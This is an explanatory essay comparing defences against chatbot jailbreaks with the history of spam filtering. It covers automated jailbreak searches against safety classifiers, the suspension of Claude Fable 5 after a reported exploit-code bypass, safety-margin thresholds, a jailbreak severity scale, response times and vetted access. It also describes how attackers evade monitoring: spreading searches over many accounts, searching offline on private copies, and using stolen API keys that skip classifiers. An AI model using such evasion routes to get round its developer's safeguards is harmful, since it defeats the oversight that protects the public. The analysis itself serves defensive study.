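For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined new automated attacks with tests on jailbreaks found earlier. The old jailbreaks are a fixed list, but they help check that earlier fixes still work in a new model. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result does not measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find a jailbreak that works on Astra.

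### Monitoring many interactions

The seven hours of expert work, like the 27 and 100 hours in Anthropic's bounty programme, were needed only to find a jailbreak the first time. Reusing it takes much less time. The protection those hours give depends partly on whether the developer notices the search and fixes the weakness before the jailbreak spreads.

In a UK institute study, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) concluded that effective defence probably requires monitoring across many interactions as well as checking each one separately.

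Lowd and Meek's spammer needed between about 3,000 and 69,000 test messages to build a list of good words. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5, roughly ten times as many as even the slower spam search. In each case, the attacker learned only whether the filter had blocked the message.

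Attackers' test messages are also easier to notice than they were in 2004, when most email was spam and a blocked test looked like any other blocked message. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of real traffic, as Anthropic's final system did, would refuse about 330 of 660,000 ordinary requests. An automated search sets off many more alarms, all from whoever is running it. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans, and say that repeated alarms would probably get a standard account banned.

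An attacker could respond by spreading the search over many accounts, so the developer would have to recognise that those accounts were working together. OpenAI says it improved its safeguards for Astra so that they can better use information from several conversations.

Monitoring cannot detect an attacker's search for a working attack if it happens elsewhere, either on a private copy of the detector, as in Wagner and Soto's experiment, or on an open model. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak from another person does not need to search, so the developer can observe only the exchanges in which the recipient uses it.

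## Records from filters in public use

In 2006, companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether adding innocent words to spam could defeat Bayesian filters, the family that includes naive Bayes. Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that their opinions tended to match their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said it could. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the extra words had little effect. Graham-Cumming was not neutral either, since he belonged to the project behind POPFile, a Bayesian filter, but his article reviewed the published experiments and added a new one.

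In Graham-Cumming's earlier tests, only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through. An active attack found a small set of words that worked, but it took 10,000 test messages to a single user, who could have stopped it by switching off remote images. The new experiment poisoned a filter by flooding it with messages that each contained one made-up word, so that every genuine spam word made up a smaller share of the spam the filter had learned from. After 341,700 of these messages, 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through, or about one for every 3,400 poisoning messages.

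Graham-Cumming concluded that such attacks were "real, but either impractical or defeatable", as long as the filter's owner retrained it regularly and gave spammers no feedback. He was judging published experiments, not counting what spammers sent. Withholding feedback is hard for a chatbot because its user always sees some reply, whereas a mail provider can move a message to the junk folder without telling the sender.

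### Filtering by sender and payment

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how well filters worked by infiltrating a spam operation. They gained partial control of Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They also added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists.

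In one spam campaign advertising an online pharmacy, about 68 messages per million reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 per million at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, which they had made slightly more permissive than usual, let through about 1,300 per million. The researchers warn against ranking the services by one campaign over a short period, but the big providers clearly stopped almost all of the campaign's messages.

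Out of 350 million pharmacy messages, only 28 led someone to the purchase page. The retail price for sending a million messages was less than $80, according to the study. At $80, the campaign would have cost $28,000, or $1,000 per prospective customer, so a spammer who paid that much would probably have lost money. The researchers called spammers "economically susceptible to new defenses" (quoted in CircleID, 2008). Yet by one estimate spammers were still sending over 120 billion messages a day, which suggests that some had much lower costs.

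Some of the defences check a message's sender rather than its content, so a good-word attack cannot get a message past them. Many internet providers reject mail from any computer on a blacklist of known spam sources, and one list that Kanich and colleagues monitored held four to six million addresses at a time. Authentication standards such as SPF and DKIM help by letting the receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names.

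Spammers responded to blacklists by sending their mail through other people's computers, which had no record of sending spam. Kanich and colleagues say that blacklists drove the creation of large botnets, and that this contest changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the spam problem.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for something harder for spammers to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. A spammer could buy a new web address for less than a dollar and find another computer to host the shop, but few banks knowingly accepted such customers, and opening a new account took time and money.

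The 95% figure estimates how much of the trade the banks could interrupt, at least temporarily. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing these banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from severe setbacks before and much of their mail did not sell anything directly. One of the banks dropped the customer concerned, according to its Norwegian parent company.

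Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot usually has nothing to sell, so there is no bank to pressure. But they do need access to the model, which the developer controls.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer and weaker safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. When a safety classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

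Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, soon claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this did not disable the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said some of the published answers came from other models and the rest contained only public information. The two sides were partly using different definitions of a jailbreak.

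Another report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. The order also applied to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

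In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

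Anthropic's tests supported its view that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

The government still had reason to be cautious. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from those abilities. Three days after a release, it is hard to know whether a bypass unlocks one borderline task or many. The comparison with weaker models showed that the answers in Amazon's report were ordinary, but the government also had to consider what else the technique might produce.

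The choice of remedy is harder to defend, because restricting foreign nationals does not stop an American from using a jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and told developers to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality. Officials also disclosed little of their reasoning. When access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most of the technical evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor.

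The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says that government testers considered both the new safeguards and those in place when the government issued its order extraordinarily strong.

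When a new kind of padding gets through a spam filter, its owner similarly retrains the filter on examples of it. The 99% figure covers one known technique, just as the recovery of Lowd and Meek's filters covered padding from word lists that the filters had already seen. The figure does not measure how well the classifier handles variants, or how long it would keep working against someone who studied it. Retraining did not make Lowd and Meek's filters worse at their ordinary work, whereas the fix for Fable 5 gave its users more false positives.

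### The safety margin as a choice of threshold

Anthropic's "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, follows from the relative costs of the two kinds of error. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues devised for spam, a correct decision earns one point. If a false positive costs *k* points and a miss costs *m* points, the filter should block an input when

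odds that the input is harmful > (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

Their mildest setting, with *k* = 10 and *m* = 1, gives the threshold of 5.5 to one. If the penalty is instead 1 point for a false positive and 1,000 for a miss, the filter should block anything with odds of harm above about 0.002, or one to 500. Nearly everything it blocks close to that threshold will be harmless.

Switching to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false positive. A person may never see a legitimate email that lands in the junk folder, but a Fable 5 user whose question triggers the classifier gets a notice and an answer from another model. For a simple question, that answer may be just as good.

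The margin also helps the classifier block disguised requests. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 30 points. A harmful request that would normally score 80 now scores 50. It passes if the threshold is 60 but not if it is 40. With the lower threshold, the same jailbreak can still get a borderline request through by reducing its score from 55 to 25. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind and let through only requests in or near the margin. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 50 points would get the harmful request through even with the threshold at 40.

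For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a system by breaking into it | Block until access can be limited to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
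| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from accidental false positives |

Unlike the definition of spam, the boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other widely available models can do. It should move whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even if Fable 5 and the request stay the same.

A wide margin mostly burdens people with harmless aims. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users found the safeguards too broad. This complaint is especially serious in security, where people have to find flaws before they can fix them. The company cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. A classifier that interrupts ordinary debugging could therefore leave some software less secure.

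Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, while a crude one let people in other fields start using the model. Retraining in August reduced these blocks, mostly for everyday questions such as how to interpret a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

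Better training data may not settle all of these cases, because some beneficial research involves the same steps as harmful research. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon bypass was. Since then, Anthropic has published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four axes:

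- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

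The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is level 0, regardless of its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same discovery today would score zero because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

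Amazon's bypass would apparently also score zero, based on Anthropic's account of its tests. The comparison with existing tools can therefore determine the whole score, and the developer making that comparison may have a commercial interest in a low one. A new technique may also score low because few people have tried it on anything dangerous. The draft is still better than counting successful jailbreaks, because a single severe jailbreak can matter more than thousands of minor ones. A miss rate describes a spam filter reasonably well because one missed advertisement does a mail provider about as much harm as another.

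### Speed of response

The first AI security engineers were the spam teams at companies such as Google and Facebook, according to *AI Cyber League*, AI Village's description of a contest in which teams attack and defend chatbots. It quotes Pedram Keyani, who helped found Facebook's site integrity team in 2007 and now works at OpenAI: "We measured ourselves on the speed we could detect and respond". AI Village, a community of security researchers, considers jailbreaks inevitable and thinks the real test for Anthropic is how quickly and effectively it fixes them, including those that nobody reports to it.

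AI Village recommends tracking two quantities, the time attackers need to find a reliable bypass and the time defenders need to respond. If attackers start looking for a new bypass as soon as the defenders fix the last one, then

share of time exposed = time to respond / (time to bypass + time to respond)

If a bypass takes 27 days to find and 3 days to fix, the system is exposed 10% of the time. Halving the response time reduces this to about 5%, and doubling the time attackers need has exactly the same effect. A team that can't make its classifier twice as hard to beat may find it easier to respond faster.

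Response time starts when attackers find a bypass, so it includes the time defenders take to notice it. AI Village says experienced teams spend most of their time on detection, because it is remarkably hard to notice that a filter has failed. Once they notice a failure, they can use a simple blocklist to hold back the attack while they retrain the filter.

Anthropic made similar plans in May 2025, when it first used its Constitutional Classifiers to protect a new model, Claude Opus 4. It described an approach of making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that occur and improving the defences. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year.

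Anthropic thought this was tolerable because it expected a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked for a day would not help enough. But it acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. Even a fast response could then come too late, whereas stopping a spam campaign halfway still prevents half the damage.

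Anthropic expected it could often fix a weakness in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, although a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

The company tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which people attacked its classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is stronger evidence than the 99% figure for Fable 5, because the later half was not in the training data. However, the attackers wrote those prompts against the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to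 21.5%.

To learn of jailbreaks early, Anthropic paid for reports of them and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. It offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour if finding one takes a skilled person 50 hours. It said it might raise its rewards if it found that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. Payment processors could make spam less profitable by refusing to serve spammers, whereas a bounty works by making it more profitable to report a jailbreak than to sell it.

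A slow attack also gives the developer more time to notice it. In a public contest against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. After getting through seven, each of the four needed at least three more hours for the last.

### Vetted access and sender reputation

A classifier cannot distinguish two identical requests from different people, however quickly its developer retrains it. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses in its high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation. Mail providers faced a similar limit when they judged messages by their words alone, and sender reputation gave them other evidence.

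Developers have started to use this kind of evidence too. According to the 2025 report, Anthropic exempted some customers from its classifiers after manually checking that each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now also gives verified professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI does something closer to blacklisting when it makes GPT-6 Astra quicker to refuse requests from users the company considers high-risk.

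Mail providers judge a server by the messages it has already sent, and they can tolerate some spam from a new sender before blocking it. A model developer may not want to wait for a user's first dangerous request, so it has to judge people beforehand by their credentials and employer. This probably makes access harder for independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

Vetting also gives attackers a reason to steal a trusted identity, as spammers did when they hijacked computers with clean records. The 2025 report covers an attacker who gets approval under false pretences and one who steals an approved customer's API key, the code that gives a program access to the model. Anthropic judged both unlikely because it monitors approved customers' use and watches for leaked keys. But a stolen key would be more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks, since it would remove the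 classifiers without making the model's answers worse.

Checks on users also reduce their privacy. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, a change it says hurt its relations with customers.

### Delaying a release

A model developer can hold back a new model until its filters are ready, while a mail provider has to keep delivering mail with the filter it has. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. "We found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

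Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is consistent with Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. Anthropic set the standard for its classifiers and will decide when they meet it, although outside evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to that of employees.

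Withholding a model protects against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, while retraining on known jailbreaks may not. But withholding also keeps the model's benefits from everyone outside the company and its chosen partners, and it doesn't protect against a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. In June, Anthropic accepted a very broad biology filter on Fable 5 to avoid a delay of weeks or months, but by November it had chosen to delay instead.
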